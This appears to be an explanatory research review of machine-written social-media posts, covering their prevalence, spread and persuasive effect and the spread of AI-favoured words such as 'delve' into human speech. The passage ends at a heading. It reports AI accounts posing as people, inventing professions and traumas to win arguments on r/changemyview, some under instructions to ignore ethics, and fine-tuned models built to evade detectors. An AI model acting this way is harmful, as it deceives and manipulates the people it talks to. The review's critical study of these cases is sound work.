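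People who install a detector aren't typical users, which could bias the figures in either direction. Spero told 404 Media that the figures are probably a lower bound, because such people are more likely to mute or block accounts that post machine-written text. But people might also install a detector because their feeds are already full of it. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) quotes a GPTZero user, a software engineer in Manchester, who is annoyed by how many posts the tool flags. If many users work in technology, their feeds may contain more machine-written text than most, since Sun and colleagues found the highest machine-written shares on Medium in articles about technology and software.

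Heavy users may also count for more in GPTZero's data, because GPTZero limits free accounts to 100 scans an hour but sets no limit for paying customers.

Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reports that the average share of posts flagged by GPTZero rose from 10% early in the year to 19% in July. The first figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the second adds Facebook and YouTube. Facebook's 25% would have raised the average and YouTube's 5% would have lowered it, so the net effect depends on how many posts came from each. The rise on LinkedIn alone, from about 30% in March to 42% in July, is better evidence of real growth, although the users posting there may also have changed.

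Since July, GPTZero's average has stayed between 18% and 19%. Yet the company's promotional page for the extension, *AI Vision*, has featured a countdown of about five years until the internet is "100% AI", calculated from growth rates on X, LinkedIn and Reddit. Detection companies benefit when people worry about machine-written text, which is a reason to be wary of their forecasts, though it doesn't make their counts wrong.

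False positives probably don't inflate Pangram's figures much. The company puts its false positive rate at about one in 10,000, which is consistent with the few false positives Visokay and colleagues found on old web pages. Those pages were longer than many posts, and the rate could be higher on short, informal text, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to explain figures of 30% or 40% on LinkedIn.

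### Machine-written, automated and coordinated posts

These percentages describe the wording of posts, not whether software published them or whether several accounts were working together. A jobseeker who pastes a chatbot's draft into LinkedIn publishes machine-written text without automation. A bot that reposts newspaper headlines is automated, but people wrote the headlines. Fifty volunteers who each type their own message at an agreed hour are coordinated, but their messages are neither machine-written nor automated. A political campaign run by bots with a language model can be machine-written, automated and coordinated.

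LinkedIn detects and blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day, according to Hari Srinivasan, its chief product officer (Fortune, 2026). Because LinkedIn blocked these comments, they can't be part of the 42% that GPTZero's users saw.

Figures on "inauthentic" accounts are another kind of measure. Cyabra, a company that looks for signs of online manipulation, examined discussion of Georgia's 2026 race for governor. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports that Cyabra classed the accounts behind up to one in four replies on X as inauthentic during periods that included the week of a debate. Hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another. Cyabra did not identify who ran them.

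Cyabra's 25% isn't comparable with GPTZero's 13% for X. Cyabra classified accounts, and inauthentic accounts may post human-written text and genuine accounts may post chatbot text. The 25% is also a peak for one heated subject rather than an average for the platform.

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (PLOS ONE), Grimme (2026) tried to connect wording with coordination. Grimme had GPT write messages, hid them in streams of real posts, and tested several detectors on the individual messages. Grimme then combined the results by user, time and topic, and the planted campaigns showed up clearly.

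Combining results across posts helps because a group of posts can be suspicious even when no single verdict is reliable. If a detector with a false positive rate of 2% flags 20 of 100 posts made about a new topic within an hour, chance is unlikely to explain the result. This reasoning assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but real supporters who copy the same slogan could all trigger the same false alarm.

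Grimme then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of both AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This result is weaker than the one for the planted campaigns because nobody has a list of the real campaigns to check it against. The method also depends on a detector that judges single messages. Dawkins and colleagues built fine-tuned models whose output could get past many such detectors, and they recommend also using other evidence, such as how often accounts post and whether they act as a group.

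### Who posts machine-written text, and why

Many people use AI because they want help writing posts. LinkedIn added a "Write with AI" button, later renamed "Enhance post", and a spokesperson told 404 Media that AI can help members "beat the blank page problem". Dawkins and colleagues note that it can also help people post in a language they don't know well. Spero observes that people use AI more for professional posts under their real names than on casual, anonymous platforms. This suggests that ordinary members, rather than bots, post much of the machine-written text on LinkedIn, although bots can also use realistic names and photographs.

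Sun and colleagues picked 1,000 Medium writers who had published at least ten articles, at least one of which the detector OSM-Det had flagged, and ran the detector on all their articles. For writers with up to 1,000 followers, it flagged an average of 54% of articles. Writers with more followers tended to have lower shares. One possible reason is that people with small followings use chatbots to publish more often, in the hope of gaining an audience. The 54% doesn't describe small accounts in general, because every writer in the sample had at least one flagged article.

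Companies also use posts to promote products. According to 404 Media, some promote themselves on Reddit because AI search tools often draw on the site.

Some people post for money. X, Facebook and Medium have all run schemes that pay certain users according to the attention their posts attract. A chatbot makes posts so cheap to produce that hundreds can be profitable together even if most earn nothing. None of the counts separates paid posts from unpaid ones, so it is unclear how much machine-written posting is done for money.

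Political operators may use fake supporters to create the impression of a crowd, which is called astroturfing. Dawkins and colleagues stress that the posts need not contain anything false. The deception is that the supporters don't exist, so checking the posts' claims may not reveal it. Language models make it cheap to word each fake supporter's posts differently. Rajiv Garg, a professor at Emory University, told WSB-TV that accounts can now send messages "for pennies", and that some operations only aim to create division and uncertainty. Such an operation could have attacked both candidates in Georgia, but the attacks could also have come from two rival operations, each targeting the other's candidate.

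## Whether machine-written posts spread among people

A machine-written post can spread in four ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others:

- People see it, because it appears in a feed or thread they are reading.
- They vote on it or reply to it, which platforms call engagement.
- They pass it on to people who hadn't seen it, by reposting it or repeating what it said.
- It changes what they later write or believe, compared with what they would have written or believed without it.

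Platform records can show views, engagement and reposts, but not whether a post changed what people write or believe. Someone may share a post to mock it, or change their mind because of it without voting on it. Votes and replies can also come from bots, and on forums used only by AI agents, they all do.

### GPT-4chan, a natural experiment from 2022

Half a year before ChatGPT's release, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, had bots pose as people and post a language model's output on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Kilcher had made the model by further training an existing one, GPT-J, on posts from the same board from 2016 to 2019. Many users of the board post racist and antisemitic messages, and the model learned to do the same. The Gradient (2022) reports that the bots wrote 15,000 posts in 24 hours and over 30,000 in a few days.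 By Kilcher's count, the 15,000 were more than 10% of the board's posts that day.

There were so many posts that anyone who read a few threads almost certainly saw some of them. The bots interacted with users, and Kilcher kept logs of those exchanges. Users were confused at first, but the bots' behaviour soon gave them away. They posted all over the board, far more often than a person could, and all appeared to be in the Seychelles. According to Kilcher, users wondered why someone from there was posting in every thread and making somewhat incoherent statements about themselves. The best-documented discussion was therefore about who the poster was, and it is unclear how far users took up what the posts said.

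Kilcher called the project a "prank" that had no effect on users beyond this puzzlement, and asked critics for a concrete example of harm. One critic compared this to a polluter asking for a specific case of lung cancer. Neither side had the data to settle the matter, because nobody had measured what users wrote or believed before the bots arrived and after they left. The Gradient found that Kilcher had planned a paper on the release as a sort of Turing test (whether people can tell a machine from a person), but dropped the idea. Even that paper might not have measured influence, because the logs could show who replied to a bot but not whether those people posted differently a month later.

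A simple before-and-after comparison would have had problems too. The news changes what people discuss from week to week, so researchers would have needed a similar board without bots for comparison. Because the model imitated the board, its posts mostly expressed views that users already held, in their own style. If users had written more such posts afterwards, it would have been hard to tell whether the bots had influenced them or they were continuing as before. It is therefore unknown whether the 30,000 posts had a lasting effect.

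### Votes on Reddit

The largest study of engagement, *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), began with 38 million comments and 4 million submissions (the posts that open a thread) from 51 popular Reddit communities, or subreddits, from January 2022 to December 2024. The researchers excluded texts shorter than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), which left 9 million comments and 2.1 million submissions. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which compares how probable a text is under a language model with how probable slightly different versions of it would be. They counted a text as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or more.

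Under this strict rule, machine-written comments were rare in most places, with occasional peaks. The highest was 8.5% of comments on r/teenagers in February 2023, followed by 7.7% on r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% on r/askscience, both in July 2023. The share on r/politics never went above 1.3%, and r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth had hardly any machine-written text. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the overall estimate, so these figures are a better guide to where machine-written text was common than to how much there was. On average, at most about 2% of users had any comments flagged, and between 10% and 40% of those users' comments were flagged.

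La Cava and colleagues measured engagement as a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes. They compared machine-written and human comments only within the same subreddit and month, where there were at least 50 of each, which gave 102 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew 1,000 random samples of human comments, each as large as the machine-written group, and tested whether each sample's scores differed from those of the machine-written comments. They counted a difference as real if it was statistically significant in more than half of the samples.

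There was no such difference in 76 of the 102 comparisons. The machine-written comments scored higher in 25 and lower in one (r/worldnews in June 2023). Ten of the cases came from r/relationship_advice, where the average effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.28. Cliff's delta is calculated by pairing every machine-written comment with every human one, then subtracting the share of pairs in which the human comment scored higher from the share in which the machine-written one did. Without ties, 0.28 would mean that the machine-written comment scored higher in 64% of the pairs.

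Some of these 25 cases are doubtful. Seven come from r/teenagers, and the earliest of those is from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. The researchers read the early flagged comments, found little punctuation and a lot of repetition, and suspected that primitive text generators had written them. But teenagers could easily have written or copied such comments, and repetition makes text predictable, which makes this kind of detector more likely to flag it.

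Matching by subreddit and month also leaves other differences uncontrolled. Machine-written comments were longer (339 words against 265 in the support communities), and longer comments may attract more votes whoever writes them. The researchers acknowledge that topic and the author's popularity could also matter. A comparison with only 50 comments on each side can easily miss a modest difference, so the 76 inconclusive results don't establish that the two kinds of comment did equally well.

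Engagement with machine-written submissions was also mostly indistinguishable from engagement with human ones, but unlike with comments, the significant differences favoured people slightly more often. Human submissions scored higher in eight quarterly comparisons and machine-written ones in six. Machine-written submissions did worse on r/CryptoCurrency and r/writing, and better on r/AITAH, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers suggest that readers look at submissions more critically than at comments.

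Reddit users seem to have mostly voted for long machine-written comments about as much as for long human ones. On advice forums, they may have favoured the machine-written comments, perhaps because chatbots write warmly. The study measured votes, so it can't show whether anybody followed the advice.

### Posts that people pass on

In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) analysed 24.7 million posts from July to September 2024 about the US presidential election. Their detector flagged the text of 1.4% of posts as AI-generated, and GPT-4o classed 12% of the images the same way. The text figure is uncertain because a false positive rate of 1% would account for most of it.

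The researchers also report that about 3% of "text sharers" posted 80% of the machine-written texts. The 3% must refer to all 3.1 million users in the data, most of whom posted no machine-written text. That is roughly 93,000 accounts, over half of the 171,000 that posted any. If the 3% referred only to those 171,000 accounts, the other 166,000 would have posted only 68,000 of the roughly 339,000 texts the detector flagged, which is less than one each. The similar figure for images, 10% of sharers, must also refer to everyone who posted an image.

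"Sharing" in these figures means posting. To find out whose posts other people retweeted, Chen and colleagues gave each account an h-index, a measure borrowed from the ranking of scientists. An account scores 5 if at least five of its posts with AI-generated content got at least five retweets each. Among accounts above a minimum level of activity, the top 1% consisted of 175 accounts for AI-generated text and 128 for AI-generated images.

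People do pass on some of these accounts' AI-generated posts, but this doesn't show that AI helped the posts spread. The researchers didn't compare them with human-written posts by the same accounts, whose followers may retweet almost anything they publish. Paid prominence may also have helped, since 83% of the top image accounts subscribed to X Premium, which gives priority in replies and searches. The top accounts also scored higher on a test for automation, so some of the retweets may have come from linked bots, though the study didn't check this.

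*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025), a study of images on Reddit, shows why votes and reposts need to be measured separately. The researchers collected 5,660 posts from five subreddits, including r/politics, r/conspiracy and r/deepfakes. They grouped posts of the same image into about 1,800 cascades, each meant to represent an original and its reposts. They then used software to label each post as AI-generated, misinformation, both or neither.

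| Label | Average score per post | Average comments per post | Average posts per cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6,321 | 423 | 2.3 |
| AI-generated only | 1,809 | 204 | 5.1 |
| Misinformation only | 35,567 | 2,433 | 2.6 |
| Both | 22,991 | 1,282 | 27.0 |

AI-generated images without misinformation got the fewest votes and comments, yet their cascades were about twice as long as those of ordinary images. Images labelled as both AI-generated and misinformation had by far the longest cascades. But Chauhan and colleagues also merged posts when the same author had published similar images, so one user could produce a long cascade without anyone else sharing them. Even the longest kind of cascade reached only 1.1 subreddits on average. The misinformation labels are also unreliable, because the software agreed with human reviewers on only about 80% of post titles. The study therefore doesn't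 establish that AI-generated misinformation spreads furthest, though the idea is worth testing on better data. Images may also spread differently from text.

Editors can also spread machine-written text, and publishing it gives it their outlet's credibility. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write articles in their names, and that legitimate outlets published some of these articles. This doesn't show how many readers believed the stories.

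### The undisclosed experiment on r/changemyview

On the subreddit r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta". The subreddit is one of the few places online where people routinely record that they have changed their minds. Researchers at the University of Zurich used it to test whether language models could persuade people who didn't know they were in an experiment.

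The researchers ran AI-powered accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their own summary, describes how they assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of comment:

- For generic comments, the models saw only the post.
- For personalised comments, they also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
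- For community-aligned comments, the researchers used a model they had trained further on earlier comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the software wrote 16 draft comments, and a language model chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen comment for harmful content, and an account then posted it, typically after a delay of around 15 minutes.

Personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, community-aligned ones 9%, and comments by human users 3%. The researchers concluded that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people, and that the personalised comments did better than 99% of individual users. The accounts collected over 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation.

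The researchers assigned the three kinds of comment at random, so they could compare them fairly. Personal information made almost no difference. Training on earlier winning comments seems to have hurt, which is surprising, but the researchers also used a different mix of models for those comments.

The comparison with people is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or machine writers. Every post in the experiment got a machine-written comment, so there was no untreated group either. The 3% comes from whatever users happened to write, including hurried comments, while each machine-written comment had won a tournament against other drafts. The result held when the researchers allowed for how quickly the comments appeared. But they excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because users later deleted them. If users were more likely to delete a thread when the discussion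 went badly, the remaining posts would make the models look more persuasive than they were.

The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of about 8%. These totals cover a different set of comments from the summary, which counts only those on 478 posts that stayed online. The 8% rate is still well above 3%, but less than half the rate for generic and personalised comments.

Invented life stories may explain some of the success. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 43% the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. An honest human commenter won't always have a relevant career or trauma to mention. The experiment therefore tested models that could invent identities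 and experiences, and a model that didn't do this might have done worse.

A delta is also a limited measure of belief. The poster awards it in public, often for a partial change of view, and the researchers don't report checking whether people still held the new view a week later.

The experiment drew severe ethical objections because users hadn't consented to take part, the software had profiled them from their posting histories, and the accounts had posed as people with particular professions and traumas. The researchers told the moderators only on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators informed users on April 26. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the moderators called the experiment wrong and said its novelty didn't excuse it. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".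 Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

The researchers had approval from the university's ethics committee and reviewed every comment before posting it. They argued that platforms need to know about such risks to guard against them. But Jaidka and Ahmed note that at least some of the models had instructions to ignore ethical implications when persuading people.

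*I understand your perspective* (2026) used a fairer human benchmark without deceiving forum users. Language models responded to existing r/changemyview discussions, and paid participants compared the responses with human comments that had changed the poster's view. In 83% of cases, the participants thought the machine-written argument was more likely to succeed. However, they were guessing what would persuade someone else, and may have mistaken a well-written argument for a convincing one.

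### Whether readers can tell

Machine-written posts might spread less if readers recognised and ignored them. In most experiments, people do only slightly better than chance.

SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) covers a study published in PNAS that November by a team including three Georgetown University researchers. The researchers showed 1,122 people real social media posts about the 2024 US presidential debate alongside AI-generated ones. Participants identified the AI-generated post in 58.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with posts in the style of TikTok than with those in the style of X. They also tended to think negative posts were human and positive ones were AI-generated, so a model told to sound angry might fool more people.

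Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told SMC España that the supposedly human posts could have included some by bots or chatbot users. This would make people look worse at the task than they are, but probably not by much. If one in ten of the "human" posts was really machine-written, participants could only have guessed in those cases, and they would have judged 59.6% of the others correctly.

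In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people a Reddit post with two comment threads of the same length and structure, one real and one generated by a language model. Participants picked out the human thread 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time when the generated thread came from GPT-4o and 56% when it came from Meta's Llama 3. Longer threads weren't clearly easier to judge, although they contain more evidence.

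Bouleimen and colleagues also asked participants how they had recognised the machines. The most successful participants most often mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm and humour. The models had only a basic instruction to behave like Reddit users, and Dawkins and colleagues' experiment with tweets from fine-tuned models suggests that a little extra training can remove many such clues.

People are no better at identifying longer machine-written texts. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably tell machine-written texts from human ones. Spending time with the accounts doesn't necessarily help either. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* describes an earlier experiment in which people discussed politics on a private social network for four days at a time. They knew that some of the accounts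 were bots, but when asked which, they were wrong 58% of the time.

People also mistake authentic content for AI-generated content. ISD, a research organisation that studies online manipulation, examined posts about AI in the 2024 US election and found that users misjudged whether content was authentic 52% of the time. Some dismissed everything from a candidate or their supporters as AI-generated. Readers who suspect everything will catch more machine-written posts but will also reject real ones.

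Being told to look for machines probably makes readers in experiments more alert than usual. According to the Zurich researchers, nobody on r/changemyview suggested in four months that AI had written the comments posted from their accounts. But forum regulars can look at an account's history and notice how often it posts, and evidence of this kind exposed the bots on 4chan.

Readers may find a text convincing even when they know a machine wrote it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026). They were just as persuasive when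 labeled as written by AI as when labeled as written by a human expert, and most participants believed the labels. This is firmer evidence of changed opinions than a delta, but researchers gave participants the messages to read, and many people on a real forum would have scrolled past them.

### Why equal engagement doesn't prove influence

Upvotes are not a reliable measure of influence, because people often upvote what they already believe. Suppose 60 of 100 readers upvote a comment that recommends seeing a doctor about a persistent cough. If all 60 would have given the same advice anyway, the comment hasn't changed their views. Another comment might get only five upvotes but teach ten readers who don't respond something that they later repeat.

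For a given reader, let Y₁ be the chance of later making a particular claim after seeing the post, and Y₀ the chance without having seen it. The influence of the post is then

average of (Y₁ − Y₀) over everyone who saw it

Each reader either saw the post or didn't, so researchers can't observe the same person in both situations and have to compare groups. La Cava and colleagues compared votes on two kinds of comment, but votes don't appear in the formula, so their comparison doesn't estimate Y₁ or Y₀.

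The total engagement that machine-written posts receive also depends on how many there are. If 1% of comments are machine-written and each gets as many votes as a human comment, together they get only about 1% of the votes. But an operator who can publish thousands of posts could have a large effect even if each post gets only average engagement.

A randomised experiment on a forum could measure influence directly. Researchers would randomly assign each thread to receive a machine-written comment making a specific claim, a human-written comment making the same claim with similar length and timing, or no added comment. Comparing the threads given machine-written comments with those given no comment would show whether the comments influenced people. Comparing them with the threads given human-written comments would show whether it mattered that a machine wrote them.

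The claim should be true, harmless and little known, so that researchers can recognise it if it turns up later. They would follow everyone who opened the threads, including those who never voted or replied, and check what these readers wrote elsewhere over the following weeks. They could then survey the readers about what they believed. It makes sense to randomise threads rather than readers, because people in the same thread see each other's replies.

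Such an experiment would have to be large. If 2% of readers would mention the claim anyway and the comment raised this to 3%, researchers would need about 3,800 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if readers of the same thread tend to behave alike.

Members would also have to agree in advance to a study in which some posts may be machine-written. Knowing this could make them warier than ordinary readers, so the experiment might underestimate how much machine-written posts influence people who don't expect them.

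## Whether people take up the wording and ideas of language models

People's later wording can sometimes show whether a post influenced them, which votes and replies can't. Language models use certain words, such as "delve", far more than people used to. If people who read model output or talk to models start using these words more often, the models may be the cause.

If a word such as "delve" becomes more common in writing, the increase is hard to interpret, because writers may have pasted in a chatbot's text without adopting the word themselves. Unscripted speech is a better test, since speakers have to find words on the spot and can't paste them.

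### Where the words come from

Models seem to acquire much of this vocabulary in post-training, and the best evidence is still Juzek and Ward's work on Llama. When continuing medical abstracts, the base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the tuned version used it 51 times. The tuned version used 814 different words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of them were also significantly more common in its text than in the human-written abstracts.

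In Juzek and Ward's rating experiment, participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Raters would hardly notice such a slight preference in themselves, but training on a great many ratings could still make a model use these words much more often. Juzek and Ward did not test this by training a model on their participants' choices.

"Nuanced" doesn't fit the explanation well. It had the largest increase of any word, but participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Participants may already have associated the word with AI and disliked it for that reason.

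Most of the overused words were becoming more common before language models existed. Juzek and Ward suggest that models may have picked up a change between generations from their raters, who tend to be young, and sped it up. If so, some of these words would have become more common in speech even without ChatGPT.

The words that models use unusually often also change from one version to the next. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used several OpenAI models to polish scientific abstracts. The odds that an abstract contained "delve" were about 380 times higher after editing by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered the free version of ChatGPT until May 2024. They were 40 times higher with its successor, GPT-4o, and slightly lower than in the originals with GPT-5. Any influence on speech should therefore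 have been strongest in ChatGPT's first year and a half.

### What podcasts show

Yakura and colleagues first examined 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and found the same words becoming more common there. But academics often read from a script that ChatGPT may have helped write, so the researchers turned to podcasts. The current version of their study covers 824,634 English-language episodes, or 737,083 hours of audio, published between 2017 and April 2026.

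The researchers kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. They also trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech from audio, using episodes that people had rated for hesitations, repetitions and filler words. The classifier was right about 90% of the time on episodes it hadn't been trained on. They transcribed everything with the same software because YouTube's transcripts showed a sudden, implausible increase in "um" from 2020.

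Researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They combined words whose use had followed a similar course in the six years before ChatGPT's release into a weighted average that closely tracked "delve". They then compared "delve" with this average after the release. They used only words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less.

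| Podcasts | "Delve" compared with its synthetic control, 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

In science and technology podcasts, the 95% interval for the increase in the use of "delve" runs from 22% to 63%. In the same analysis of 100 comparison words, none departed from its synthetic control as much as "delve" did. The increase in education podcasts was not quite statistically significant, and in sports podcasts the word became slightly rarer.

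The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. Speakers may have started to avoid the word because many people had heard by then that it was a sign of AI writing. They may also have seen it less often, because GPT-4o, which uses it less, had just replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo in the free version of ChatGPT. The data can't separate these two explanations.

The publicity also makes the increase harder to interpret. Complaints about "delve" were spreading online in spring 2024, during the period covered by the 44% figure, and an episode that mocks the word still counts as containing it. Results for other words are therefore more convincing. Yakura and colleagues analysed 3,535 word stems. Of the 36 that ChatGPT favours most, 28 rose relative to their synthetic controls after the release and 8 fell. The change was clear for 13 of those that rose and 2 of those that fell. At its peak, the median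 word was about 50% above its control, though peak values overstate the usual effect. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common after "delve" had declined. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, so speakers seem to have picked up some of the words it favours but not its vocabulary as a whole.

In a smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Half of each podcast's episodes came from before 2022 and half from 2023 to 2025. They tracked 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI and, for comparison, 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve". In an average weighted toward more frequent words, the AI-linked words became about 23% more common, while the synonyms did not change significantly.

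The 23% figure may be too high. The frequencies that Anderson and colleagues list for each word give an increase of about 16%. The higher figure seems to come from comparing raw counts, even though the later episodes contain more words. The same correction would turn the synonyms' 3% increase into a 3% decrease, so the two groups would still differ.

Results for single words are unreliable in a collection of this size. "Boast" more than doubled in frequency, but only from about 9 occurrences to 23. "Delve" rose by 47%, which was not statistically significant, and "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. Lex Fridman's long interviews also supplied about a fifth of the words in the earlier period and nearly a third in the later one, so the speaking habits of one host and his guests could have affected the result.

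### Scripts, topics and older trends

Even conversational podcasts contain some scripted speech. Anderson and colleagues could not remove every advertisement or prepared question, and the classifier that Yakura and colleagues used must have let some scripted episodes through. If one in ten of their remaining episodes were scripted, "delve" would have had to become more than five times as common in those episodes to produce a 44% overall increase by themselves. That is a large rise, but the word spread very quickly in scientific writing, so scripts may account for part of the increase.

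Changes of topic could explain why some words became more common. "Align" rose by 37% in the smaller study, but people who discuss AI often talk about aligning it with human values. Yakura and colleagues found similar effects in their data. "Vaccine" surged during the pandemic, and "prompt" became more common once people began writing prompts for chatbots. "Boast" and "meticulous" have no obvious connection with AI or recent events.

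Trends that began before ChatGPT are harder to rule out. A comparison of two periods, like the one by Anderson and colleagues, can't distinguish the effect of ChatGPT from a rise that was already under way. They point out that expressions such as "touch base" also spread quickly in the 2000s without AI.

The synthetic control deals with this better, because it accounts for how each word's use was already changing. Yakura and colleagues also repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in other months. They tried 28 earlier dates whose follow-up periods all ended before the real release, and found on average no acceleration in the use of words typical of ChatGPT. The acceleration appeared only with dates around the real release, and was greatest with September 2023. One word might have taken off then by chance, but it is unlikely that so many words typical of ChatGPT would have done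 so together.

Neither study recorded whether the speakers used ChatGPT. Some may have picked up "meticulous" from a colleague's report or from another podcast, in which case the model influenced them indirectly. The speakers were podcast hosts and guests talking in English, so the results may not hold for people in general.

### How people adapt to a chatbot

An experiment with 496 people, also by Yakura and colleagues, tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's choice of words. Participants played a game in which they had to identify one of six pictures from a chatbot's written description. For each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the chatbot was randomly assigned one to use. After every round, participants described the picture aloud. They said a given word in 61% of cases if the chatbot had used it, and in 17% if the chatbot had used its synonym.

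The participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures without the chatbot. The figures were now 58% and 23%, so most of the effect remained. Only 15 people had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

Because of the random assignment, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the effect may not last, since the whole test took place in one session. The researchers also asked participants to describe the new pictures for a future player of the same game, which may have encouraged them to stick to the game's words. And everyone already knew the word "mug", whereas it probably takes more to make someone say "meticulous" in conversation months later.

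People also pick up words from one another, so it matters whether chatbots have an unusually strong effect. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, compared the two using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period. The study included up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. For each feature of language, Blevins calculated

convergence = P(B uses it, given that A just used it) − P(B uses it)

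where A and B are the two sides of the conversation and P is a probability. Suppose someone uses a negative word such as "not" in 40% of all their messages, but in 48% of those that follow a chatbot message containing one. Their convergence score for negation is then 0.08.

ChatGPT's English-speaking users adapted to it about as much as people adapt to each other. The main exception was negation, where ChatGPT's users adapted more. For function words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, they scored 0.035 on average, compared with 0.036 for people in a collection of everyday dialogues and about 0.02 for people in technical support chats. For common nouns, ChatGPT's users scored 0.14, compared with between 0.10 and 0.13 in the other two collections.

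ChatGPT adapted to its users much more than they adapted to it. Its adaptation scores were 0.068 for function words and 0.44 for nouns, and the same imbalance appeared in all eight languages. The noun score may be higher partly because a chatbot has to answer questions, and an answer about tomatoes has to mention tomatoes. Blevins could compare these results with human conversations only in English, and measured whether people adapted during a conversation, not whether they kept using the words afterwards.

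Ordinary adaptation to chatbots' wording could still have an unusual effect on a whole population. People's friends speak in many different ways, whereas hundreds of millions of people now talk to a few chatbots with similar habits. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a source connected to many people spread its preferred word much further than a typical individual who was just as persistent. Real chatbots may spread their words less effectively than this source because they often repeat users' own words.

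### News writing in 34 languages

Most research on AI-associated words covers English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for them in about 300 million sentences of online news. For each language, Juzek cut up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini complete them, and compared its continuations with the journalists' own. In the 12 words counted from each English continuation, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

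Juzek then counted the 20 words that the model most overused in each language in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. These words became more common in 26 languages and rarer in 8, with an average change of +15.1%. Words that the model and the journalists had used equally often changed by −4.5% on average. The frequency of the AI-favoured words rose by 71% in German and 25.5% in English, but fell by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese.

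GPT-4.1 mini came out after the period that Juzek studied, so it could have learned these words from the later news rather than influencing it. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, ranked the words in much the same order in English (a correlation of 0.92), which makes that explanation less likely. Google's Gemini ranked them rather differently (a correlation of 0.46), so the results mainly concern OpenAI's models.

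A more serious difficulty is that the collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of their source, and the mix of news sites may have changed between the two periods. Such a change could explain some of the declines and some of the increases. In the 10 languages with data back to 2012, the use of selected AI-favoured words was rising slowly or not at all before 2022, and then rose more sharply.

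These figures show that AI-favoured words have spread in the news in most of the languages, but not that journalists have adopted them. When a reporter has a chatbot tidy up an article, the chatbot's words add to the count even if the reporter's own vocabulary hasn't changed. The podcast studies are therefore better evidence that people take up these words, although they cover only one language.

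### Whether the range of ideas narrows

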